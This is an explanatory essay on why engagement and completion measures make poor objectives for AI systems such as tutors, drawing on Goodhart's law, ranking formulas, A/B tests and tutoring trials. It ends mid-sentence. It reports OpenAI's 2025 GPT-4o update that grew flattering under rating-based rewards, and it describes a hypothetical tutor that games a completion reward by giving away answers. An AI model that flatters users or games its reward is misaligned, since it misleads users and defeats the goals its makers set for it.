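# Designing multi-dimensional objectives for AI systems in place of engagement or completion measures

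## Objectives, measures and proxies

The objective of an AI system is whatever its makers train, tune or select it to increase. For many systems, the objective consists of numbers that software already logs, such as the minutes people watch on a video service or the lessons they finish in an online course. Minutes, clicks, conversation turns and return visits are measures of behavioural engagement, which means observable use. A completion is a task, lesson or course logged as finished, regardless of what the person gained from it. A multi-dimensional objective replaces such a number with several outcomes, at least some of which concern the person, such as what she understood or whether she can now manage without the system.

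Teaching is a natural place to study these objectives because schools have long had to judge whether pupils who finish their work have learned from it.

### A tutor for fractions

For example, the maker of an AI tutor that teaches fractions to twelve-year-olds can log minutes used, problems finished and pupils' satisfaction ratings after a session. The outcomes the maker wants for pupils are harder to log. Pupils should still understand fractions next term, want to keep learning, and be able to adjust a recipe for four to feed six or use a map with a scale of 1:25,000.

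Sustained comprehension is understanding that a pupil shows without help after a stated delay. Motivation is a pupil's willingness to start and keep up effort, and the reasons for that willingness. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) connects motivation with the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. Transfer occurs when a pupil applies what she learned to problems she never practised (near transfer) or in settings where she never practised (far transfer).

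### From construct to proxy

Understanding and motivation are constructs, meaning qualities that people care about but cannot measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of the tests that developers run on AI models, contrasts constructs with properties such as length and weight, and uses a four-stage scheme from social science. For the tutor, the background concept is everything people loosely mean by "understanding fractions". The systematised concept is an explicit definition, for instance that a pupil can compare and add fractions with denominators up to twelve and explain why her method works. A twenty-question test would be the measurement instrument, and the pupils' scores would be the measurements. A maker who skips the explicit definition has nothing definite to check the scores against.

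A measure of something like understanding has to be checked indirectly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), on measurement in economics, draws on the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who proposed that researchers validate a measure by how it relates to other things. For example, scores on a good fractions test should rise and fall with a pupil's ability to explain why a third is more than a quarter. They should be much less related to how fast she reads, and the pattern should hold across schools. A language model can now draft many plausible marking schemes that define understanding in slightly different ways, but choosing among them still takes theory and knowledge of the subject.

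A measure is an observable quantity used to estimate a construct, and it can go wrong by covering too little of the construct or by picking up something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard names for these faults. Construct underrepresentation would occur if the fractions test contained only sums with equal denominators. Construct-irrelevant variance would occur if the marker gave credit for fluent wording, which AI systems produce easily. The paper also warns that scores can rise when people have AI at hand even though their own ability has not improved. This is a strong reason for the tutor's maker to test pupils without the AI system.

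A proxy is a measure that a system optimises in place of the outcome the measure is meant to track. Engagement is the most common proxy on the internet. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, grant that engagement is some evidence that a user values an item, and that a like is stronger evidence than a click. But people also reply because they are angry, and they watch addictive videos out of temptation. The tutor's log is ambiguous in the same way, since twenty minutes on one problem may mean that the pupil was thinking hard, that the pupil was stuck, or that someone left the tablet open during dinner.

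The number of problems a pupil finishes can also mislead, although it looks like a safer measure. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old in a programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction. Pupils worked alone through a sequence of small objectives and moved on when they scored at least 80 per cent on a test. Benny had completed more units than most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. In conversation with Erlwanger, he converted 2/10 to 1.2 by adding the numerator and denominator and then placing a decimal point. By this rule 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5, which did not trouble him. When he scored below 80 per cent, he looked for the pattern in the answer key and changed his answers to fit.

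The answer key also marked correct answers wrong, because it accepted only one form of each. Benny lost marks for writing 2/4 where the key had 1/2, and he concluded that mathematics was a "wild goose chase" after whatever answers the key contained. Erlwanger's interviews with one boy cannot show how many of his classmates had similar rules, but they do show that a pupil can pass many mastery tests with badly wrong ideas. Penn State World Campus, which assigns the study in a course, points out that many computer-based self-guided programmes work in much the same way today.

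### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure that becomes a target tends to lose its link with what it measured. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities.

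In the fractions tutor's first months, pupils who finish more problems might also understand more, because finishing a problem takes some understanding. The maker notices the correlation and starts choosing between versions of the tutor by how many problems pupils finish. A version with clearer explanations raises the count, and pupils benefit. Later, a version with easier problems raises it further, as does one that gives the answer in its last hint. Because the maker selected for the count, finishing a problem now takes little understanding, and the count no longer indicates how much pupils understand.

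The typical pattern is early gains followed by losses. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it in small simulated worlds such as grids and random networks of states. They gave a program an imperfect proxy to maximise and gradually increased the pressure while tracking the true goal. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true goal first improved and then got worse. That percentage depends on the worlds and goals they sampled, so it does not estimate the rate in commercial products, but it shows that the effect is common, though not inevitable. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) relates the severity of the effect to how often the proxy and the goal disagree by an extreme amount.

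The psychologist Donald Campbell, quoted in The New Republic, thought achievement tests were valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence. Once scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they lose that value and distort the teaching as well. The tutor's maker therefore cannot solve the problem just by replacing minutes with test scores. The problem is also built into how AI is trained. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) observes that deep learning, the method behind today's large models, is by definition a process in which a measure is the target.

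### Where an objective acts

In an AI system, an objective can serve as the reward in training, the function that ranks content or next steps, and the criterion a company uses to decide whether to launch a change.

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Over a long task, the aim is to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. To train a language model this way, the trainer gives it a prompt, the model writes several responses, the scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. For the fractions tutor, an action would be its next message to the pupil. If the maker sets the reward at one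 point per finished problem, a tutor that gives away answers earns points faster than one that explains.

Companies usually mix several rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores responses for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, among other things, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. How an objective is measured also matters. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutors on learning gain, calls that objective right but insufficient alone, because whether it favours teaching over telling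 depends on how the trainer measures learning. The paper also notes that a reward for learning gain alone gives the tutor no incentive to encourage the pupil.

A ranking function works after training, while people use the product. When Twitter published its formula in 2023, Arvind Narayanan explained it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For every candidate post, models predicted the probability p that the user would like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplied each probability by a weight w and added up the results:

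score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Posts with higher scores appeared higher in the feed. Twitter kept the weights outside the program code because it changed them often, so the code alone did not show what the feed was optimizing for. The company, now called X, released newer code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). By X's description, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

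In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tutoring system that chose each pupil's next exercise in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. They argue that earlier systems estimate a pupil's knowledge from coarse proxies, such as right or wrong answers and time per problem. Their system also used a language model to judge how many serious attempts a pupil had made and how good her conversation with the chatbot was. The algorithm used these signals to estimate her mastery, simulated possible sequences of exercises and chose the difficulty of the next one. All pupils had the same chatbot, but they were randomly assigned either the adaptive sequence or a fixed one running from easy to hard. Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam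 taken without AI. A further analysis suggested that the gain came through greater engagement, though this is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. Engagement can apparently help learning, so designers have reason to keep recording it.

The launch criterion is easy to overlook because it is part of a company's internal procedures. Before releasing a change, a company typically runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a random share of users and compares their metrics with everyone else's. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) call the metric used to decide whether to launch the Overall Evaluation Criterion. Their best-known case is a bug in Microsoft's search engine Bing that showed some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, because people had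 to search again and the advertisements looked good by comparison.

The remedy was to treat monthly queries as the product of the number of users, sessions per user, and queries per session. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people return, while queries per session should fall, provided that people found what they came for. The raw total had combined these opposite movements.

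OpenAI also used an A/B test in deciding whether to launch its flattering update. Users in the test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went with the users, then began to withdraw the update within days and said that launching it had been the wrong decision. A developer can therefore reward an AI tutor for students' learning during training and still drift toward a tutor that maximizes time spent, if the developer uses time spent to choose which version to release.

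### One number or several

A scalar objective is a single number, while a vector objective keeps a separate number for each outcome. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) defines a vector-valued reward function as one that returns d values for each step, with d at least two, where an ordinary reward function returns one. Twitter's formula had many inputs but was still scalar, because it combined them into one score. Nearly all of those inputs were also forms of engagement.

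Suppose the maker of the fractions tutor rates two versions from 0 to 1 on comprehension, motivation and transfer. Version A gets 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and version B gets 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, both average 0.6. Only the separate scores show that pupils using version A learn a lot but do not want to continue.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for training. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that a scalar reward suffices because it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies that a weighted combination may fail to express what people want. For example, a maker may reject any version with motivation below 0.4, however good its other scores. The paper adds that an agent that receives a vector of separate rewards can adapt more readily when priorities change than one that has received only the total. To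 decide what to launch, someone still has to turn the vector into a single decision, using what is called an aggregation rule.

### The design task

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) found a common procedure in its case studies of recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for people. Designers name an outcome, turn it into a metric and use the metric to adjust the system. The fractions tutor has several outcomes, and its designers also have to account for Goodhart's law, so they need to answer three questions.

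- What should the maker measure? Minutes, finished problems and ratings are already in the log. Comprehension next term, the wish to go on and the recipe need instruments that somebody has to build, and some of the results will arrive months late.
- How should the maker combine the measures? A weighted sum lets a gain in one outcome pay for a loss in another, and a minimum for each outcome does not.
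- How will the maker find out that the measures have stopped working? Bing's numbers looked excellent during the bug, so the warning has to come from some source that the system is not already optimising.

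## Engagement as a target

The maker of the fractions tutor can record minutes, messages and return visits for free, and can see within days how a change in the product affects them. These measures are a sound objective only if people who use the tutor more also benefit more from it. Much consumer software is built on the belief that more use brings more benefit, and the argument for that belief deserves careful consideration.

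Engagement includes thought and feeling as well as the behaviour that software can log. Cognitive engagement is mental effort that shows in what a learner does, such as explaining why her method works or inferring a rule from two examples. Emotional engagement is what a person feels while using a product, such as interest, boredom or anger. Because the log records only behaviour, a pupil who clicks through forty hints in half an hour without thinking looks more engaged than one who thinks hard about a single problem and hates doing it. To learn about thought and feeling, developers have to ask pupils or read what they write.

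### The argument from choice

The case for optimising behaviour draws on revealed preference, the economists' idea that what people choose is the best evidence of what they want. It goes as follows:

- People choose what benefits them.
- Their use of a product shows what they choose.
- A version of the product that people use more therefore benefits them more.

Using engagement as a target spares a company from deciding what is good for its users and requires no surveys. For many products, engagement is also a roughly accurate guide to what is good for users, since people abandon things that waste their time.

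*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyzes what happens when people's choices only partly reflect what benefits them. In one example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If he had finished a salad instead, the host could refill it without hesitation.

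In Kleinberg and his co-authors' mathematical model, two "systems" guide a user as she looks through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2, her reflective side, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether she opens the product in the first place, taking into account the time she is likely to lose to impulse. The model treats system 2's preferences as what she actually wants.

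Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that on reflection she still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item sets off the impulse to continue, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session begins with a stretch in which she wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but impulse holds her for another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each, because she could be doing something else. Adding the two stretches gives:

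expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero. The term with p has a plus sign in the formula for length and a minus sign in the formula for benefit, so moreishness lengthens her sessions at her expense. Setting v = 2 and W = 1 gives a numerical illustration:

| Version of the product | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
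|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds her considered interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.90 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

Two of these versions produce sessions of twenty items, so a company that looks only at session length cannot tell them apart, even though one doubles what the user gains and the other leaves her with nothing. The company in the model wants its users to be happy but mistakes their behaviour for their preference. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if such a company can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user a net benefit of zero. Slightly beyond that setting she quits, so the company sees its numbers climb steadily and then loses her without warning.

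Moreishness can also help. Suppose jokes make the content more moreish and also more enjoyable on reflection, so that v rises by 0.4p. With the other numbers unchanged, her net benefit climbs from 10 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.93. Session length keeps growing as p rises. Karwowski and colleagues found the same pattern of early gains and later losses in their simulations of Goodhart's law.

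The model contains no data about real users, so it cannot show how common these situations are. It does show that we can't infer benefit from use without knowing what kind of content makes the sessions longer, which the log does not record.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied real users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid the page while collecting the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked Twitter timeline. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in a random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

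The newest tweets served as the comparison because they already reflect people's deliberate choice of whom to follow. Tweets in the ranked timeline expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers ordinarily spread, which allows comparisons between different scales). The difference therefore can't come only from people following angry accounts. Political tweets in the ranked timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and people felt worse about those opponents after reading these tweets.

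The researchers had expected readers of the ranked timeline to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests whether its rankings bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The ranking evidently favoured content that went with strong feelings of any kind, which is a reason not to treat emotional engagement as good in itself.

When asked whether they wanted such tweets, people rated the ranked ones slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement carried a little information about their wishes. For political tweets, they rated the ranked ones lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the service. The claim that people choose what benefits them had the least support for political tweets, where the ranking also provoked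 the most anger.

Participants were younger than Twitter's users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats, and the audit measured the ranking at only one point in time. Milli and colleagues also acknowledge that the ranking had some influence on the comparison, because people tend to follow accounts that an algorithm has already shown them. A ranking that shapes whom people follow over several years would make the two timelines more alike, so the audit may understate the ranking's total effect.

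### Ratings and the flattering chatbot

Training a model on users' ratings may make it more flattering, even though a thumbs-up is more deliberate than a pause over a post and seems closer to a considered judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, and began to withdraw it within days. The company had good reason to add users' ratings to the training rewards, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the ratings had probably amplified the model's flattery.

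Users rated a single answer at the moment they read it. Someone who asks whether to leave her job may enjoy hearing that her plan is brilliant and regret the advice months later. The A/B test before the launch had the same limitation, because it also recorded how people responded over a short period. Ratings are a better measure than minutes of use because they record users' opinions, but they are collected too early to catch harm that takes months to appear.

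In an August 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said it did not judge success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found the product useful.

Return visits are still behavioural engagement, but the model of inconsistent preferences gives some support for preferring them to minutes of use. In that model, the user's reflective side decides whether to open the product, so a visit shows that she expects a net benefit but not how large it is. She returns as readily for a net benefit of 1 as for 10, and she would return to a flatterer if she mistook flattery for help. The statement is also a company's account of its own intentions, and the weights the company gives to different signals in training would be stronger evidence.

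### When pupils do not use the tutor

In the model, impulse keeps people on a product for too long. Twelve-year-olds with a page of fractions more often feel an impulse to stop, or to get the answer from someone. So, unlike a social network, a tutor can fail because the people it would help do not use it.

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI platform for literacy in elementary schools. Some children worked alone, and others had an adult beside them whose job was to keep them engaged but not to teach. Although the schools set time aside for the platform, nearly half of the children working alone never used it. According to a Stanford research brief summarised in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026), 40 to 47 per cent of pupils left to work independently were non-users.

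Averages don't show how this happens. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that children who logged on stayed for about 13 minutes in an after-school programme and almost 26 minutes in class. Robinson thought these sessions were probably long enough to help. But so few children logged on that the after-school average was about two minutes a week for those working alone and three for those with an adult. Having an adult present did not make children more likely to log on. A designer who saw only the average might try to lengthen the sessions, when the problem was that many children never started one.

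The two-year experiment "One Click Away" studied Khanmigo, a chatbot inside Khan Academy, the free online programme of lessons and exercises. Khanmigo answers questions without giving away solutions, but pupils have to open it themselves. The researchers randomly assigned low-performing pupils from 18 middle schools in a Tennessee district either to Khan Academy or to a mix of other mathematics programmes and small-group teaching. Chalkbeat reports that the Khan Academy group was making faster progress in mathematics by the second year, but the researchers did not credit the chatbot. Pupils used Khanmigo on only about a third of the days they worked in Khan Academy, and many who used it sent off-topic messages or tried to get it to reveal the answer.

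The experiment compared whole programmes, so it could not isolate what Khanmigo contributed. The messages still show a problem with measuring behavioural engagement by counting turns. Ten attempts to extract an answer add ten turns to the count but involve almost no cognitive engagement with mathematics. If the maker of the fractions tutor responded to low use by rewarding the number of messages, a tutor that bargained with students over answers would score well.

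Some of the same researchers then changed the conditions of use. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, who could move on only after answering correctly. The chatbot appeared without their asking. According to Chalkbeat, pupils with the chatbot worked through the problems more slowly but answered more accurately. A week later, on similar problems without AI, they were slightly more likely to be right than the comparison group, though a week is a short delay. The chatbot became useful when the researchers built it into an exercise that pupils already had to do. A developer who judged it by problems completed per hour would have rejected it because it slowed pupils down.

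Goblins, a mathematics practice website, reached a larger share of its pupils than most such tools. In Deer Valley, Arizona, 6,000 middle-school pupils had access to it in the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor with a cartoon avatar of the pupil's own teacher helped through text, speech and a shared whiteboard. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half the pupils solved at least two problems a week. Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the end-of-year mathematics test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

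The study could not show that Goblins caused the difference, because it did not randomly assign pupils to solve two problems a week. Those who solved that many may already have been more willing to work at mathematics. Teachers also decided who would use the website, so its log partly recorded the teachers' choices. Use is therefore weaker evidence of what users choose. The same is true of most school software, where an adult sets the work.

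How good uptake looks depends on the unit of measurement. Half the pupils reached two problems a week, but only 6 per cent used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a common recommendation for educational software. Barshay points out that this is close to the "five-percent problem", the rule of thumb that only about one pupil in twenty uses such software as its makers intend. If a couple of well-chosen problems a week turn out to be enough, a thirty-minute target would lead Goblins' makers to waste pupils' time.

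### A tutor that few students opened

A trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 casts some doubt on the assumption that an unused tutor does no harm. The university had built an AI study assistant for its courses and wanted to test it before offering it to everyone. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in many subjects. They randomly chose half of the instructors to add the assistant to their classes.

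In courses whose sections differed in access to the assistant, students with access participated 0.90 standard deviations less in the university's online course system, and their final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower. The drop in participation was about as large across the full sample. The estimated loss in grades was greater for students who were the first in their families to attend university.

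According to the university's own account, *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (Maryland Today, 2026), only about 15 per cent of the students with access used the assistant, and they mostly asked it for answers. The university had hoped they would use it to quiz themselves and get feedback on their work. The trial's findings also suggest that students with access may have gone to office hours less and spent less time with instructors and classmates.

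These numbers do not fit easily with the simplest explanation, that students relied on the assistant and learned less. If the 15 per cent who used it accounted for the whole fall in grades, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), roughly enough to move an average student into the bottom one per cent. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and the study's senior author, suggested that offering the assistant may have led students to think AI was acceptable and turn to other AI tools. The trial's headline comparisons did not test this directly, but it would explain how the assistant could change the behaviour of students who never opened it.

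Bartanen (2026), an education professor, called the study important but questioned its headline result in his title, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* The study's design also gives grounds for caution. The trial randomised 30 instructors, so chance differences between the groups are much less likely to even out than its 2,379 students would suggest. A few strict markers in one group, or a few instructors who put little of their course online, could shift the results. Final grades also depend on who awards them, while scores on a common exam marked by outsiders would not vary in this way.

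Another randomised experiment had a better result. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports on 334 university students who were paid for good results on an exam, some of whom had an AI tutor while they prepared. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with having only the textbook. These students had a text to study and a financial reason to master it. The Maryland students had the assistant alongside a semester of lectures, office hours and other obligations, and its log did not record much of what it may have displaced.

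The maker of the fractions tutor can guard against that kind of harm by comparing everyone offered the tutor with everyone who was not. Comparing heavy users with light users would miss any effect on pupils who never opened it and would repeat the weakness of the Goblins study.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

If behaviour is a poor guide to benefit, someone has to define benefit, and critics object that this will be a designer. A person who enjoys arguing about politics may not want a company to improve her. On this view, relying on revealed preference has a moral advantage even where choices are an unreliable guide to what benefits the user, because it leaves her in charge. A company that replaces her choices with goals such as "wellbeing" or "growth" is being paternalist, and it has more power over what she sees than most parents have over what their children read.

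The objection has force against a designer who simply overrules people, and the model of inconsistent preferences does not resolve it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's reflective preferences should take priority, but someone could reply that her impulsive choices are also her own.

Designers can meet much of the objection by asking users what they want. Surveys and controls such as a "do not recommend" button record what people want when they stop to think, so users still set the standard. Milli and colleagues tested this on their Twitter data. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more, then rebuilt the timeline from the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. The rebuilt timeline contained less anger and less political hostility than the one Twitter had ranked.

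Most of that improvement, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, so people's considered preferences were partisan too. The pool of twenty tweets may have contained few by civil opponents, so a full platform might do better. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without pushing readers further towards their own side. But the researchers had chosen the goal of reducing hostility, so the ranking still depended on the designer's judgement, though to a smaller extent.

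Most users also rarely fill in surveys or press feedback buttons, which is why platforms still rely on engagement. Surveys have a deeper problem in teaching, because learners are poor judges of their own learning. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 52 studies of generative AI in education, which found that students can believe they are learning more with AI when they are not. A pupil can say whether she wants to understand fractions, but a test is needed to find out whether the tutor has helped her understand them.

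The paternalism objection therefore applies differently to ends and means. A designer needs an adult's agreement to set ends for her, but does not overrule her by reporting that a method doesn't work. Restrictions on how she uses a tool fall in between, and they can be ineffective even when well meant. Fischer and colleagues required one group of students to read the text on their own before consulting the AI tutor, and let another group use it whenever they liked. The students with free access did significantly better, so a designer who had imposed the reading rule for the students' benefit would have lowered their scores.

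Children are a special case, since schools decide what they should learn whether or not they agree. The goals for the fractions tutor should come mainly from teachers, parents and the curriculum. Its maker is not entitled to replace those goals with minutes of use just because minutes look neutral.

### Precondition or goal

Pupils can't learn from a tutor they never open, so its maker is right to worry when half of them stay away. The sensible target is therefore a minimum level of use, measured by something closer to cognitive engagement than minutes, such as serious attempts at a problem. Two problems a week is a candidate from the Goblins study, though a randomised trial would have to confirm it. Below the minimum, the maker should try to raise use, looking first at the lesson around the tutor, since pupils gained when the exercise itself presented the chatbot. Use above the minimum should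 earn the tutor no extra credit. If one version teaches a pupil to compare fractions in ten minutes and another takes twenty, the maker should want the faster one, but an objective that rewards minutes favours the slower one.

Engagement comes closer to being a goal when people come for the activity itself, as with a game, a novel or a comedy, because the activity doesn't need to produce a later result. Even then, time is a fair measure of success only for as long as the viewer would, on reflection, choose to keep watching. A person who wanted half an hour of comedy and watched for three hours has not benefited six times as much, and the company can find this out by asking her the next morning.

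Some uses belong to both kinds. When a learner practises Spanish by talking to a chatbot, the time she spends in conversation is part of the learning, and she may also enjoy it for its own sake. The chatbot's maker can reasonably reward conversation time up to a point, provided that the learner does the talking and can also hold a conversation without the chatbot.

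## Completion as a target

Completion looks like a better target than minutes of use, because a product earns credit for getting people to finish something rather than for keeping them there. The fractions tutor logs a problem as finished when the pupil enters the right answer. An online course logs a learner as finished when she opens the last lesson or passes the last quiz. A coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs programs with little supervision, finishes a job when the changed program passes its tests.

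The coding agent's user wants the program, but a teacher sets 1/3 + 1/4 so that the pupil learns to add fractions by working it out, not because anyone needs the answer. If the tutor supplies the answer, the log records a finished problem, but the pupil has missed the practice it was meant to provide.

### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of experiments on memory and motor skills, defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and transfer. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice or immediately afterwards, such as a student finishing a problem.

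People and animals can learn without performing better. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food until day 11, and until then made as many errors as rats that never got any. When the food appeared, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food from the start, so they had been learning the maze before their performance improved.

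Performance can also improve at the expense of learning. Practising one thing over and over usually raises scores during the session, while spreading the practice out usually helps people retain it. Researchers found that British postal workers learned to type postcodes more effectively when they practised less each day over more days. Soderstrom and Bjork add that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

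Bjork (2009) explains the difference by distinguishing a memory's retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now, from its storage strength, which is how well established it is. A pupil who has just watched the tutor add 1/3 and 1/4 can add 1/3 and 1/5 by the same steps, whether or not she will remember them on Friday. Working out the steps herself would have been slower and produced more mistakes, but that effort helps establish the method in her memory. Help that removes the effort can therefore raise her practice score and lower her score on a later test.

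A completion target also determines when practice stops. In a 1929 experiment by Krueger, one group studied lists of words until they could recall every word, and another group continued past that point for the same number of rounds again. The second group remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. A tutor that is rewarded for finished lessons is not rewarded for offering those extra rounds.

This also helps to explain why learners misjudge their own learning: as Bjork (1999) warned, good performance during training can fool them.

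### Practice with AI, exams without it

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a test of AI help at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and they sat an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

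The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes in its instructions, along with an order to give hints and hold back the answer. The scores below, out of 100, add each estimated effect to the average of the textbook group:

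| Condition | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with the textbook, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. A school that chose between them by practice scores would have picked GPT Base, even though students learned less with it. The school would also have badly overrated GPT Tutor, which more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores about the same as with the textbook.

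Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The researchers also checked whether it had harmed pupils by misleading them, since it got the practice problems right only 51 per cent of the time. Where GPT Base made more logical errors, its users' practice scores dropped sharply, but their scores on the matching exam problems barely changed. If the researchers are right, a more accurate model would not fix the problem, because it would raise practice scores further and give pupils even less to work out.

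The pupils' own assessments would not have revealed the harm. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. The study covers only one school. The exam came straight after practice, so a delayed test would be needed to show how much of the difference lasted.

Evidence about whole courses is harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored substantially higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. According to the paper, assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the results don't establish that AI caused the gap.

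### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn at work are under more pressure to finish than pupils are. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, involved 52 programmers who wrote two short programs using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and instructions to work as fast as possible, then took a quiz without AI.

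People who had the assistant did better on the usual measures of completion and speed, but worse on the quiz. All 26 of them finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. They were also about two minutes faster on average, although a difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary gives their average quiz score as 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for the others, but the paper puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which the researchers think is how they learned to do it.

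Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the people with the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six groups:

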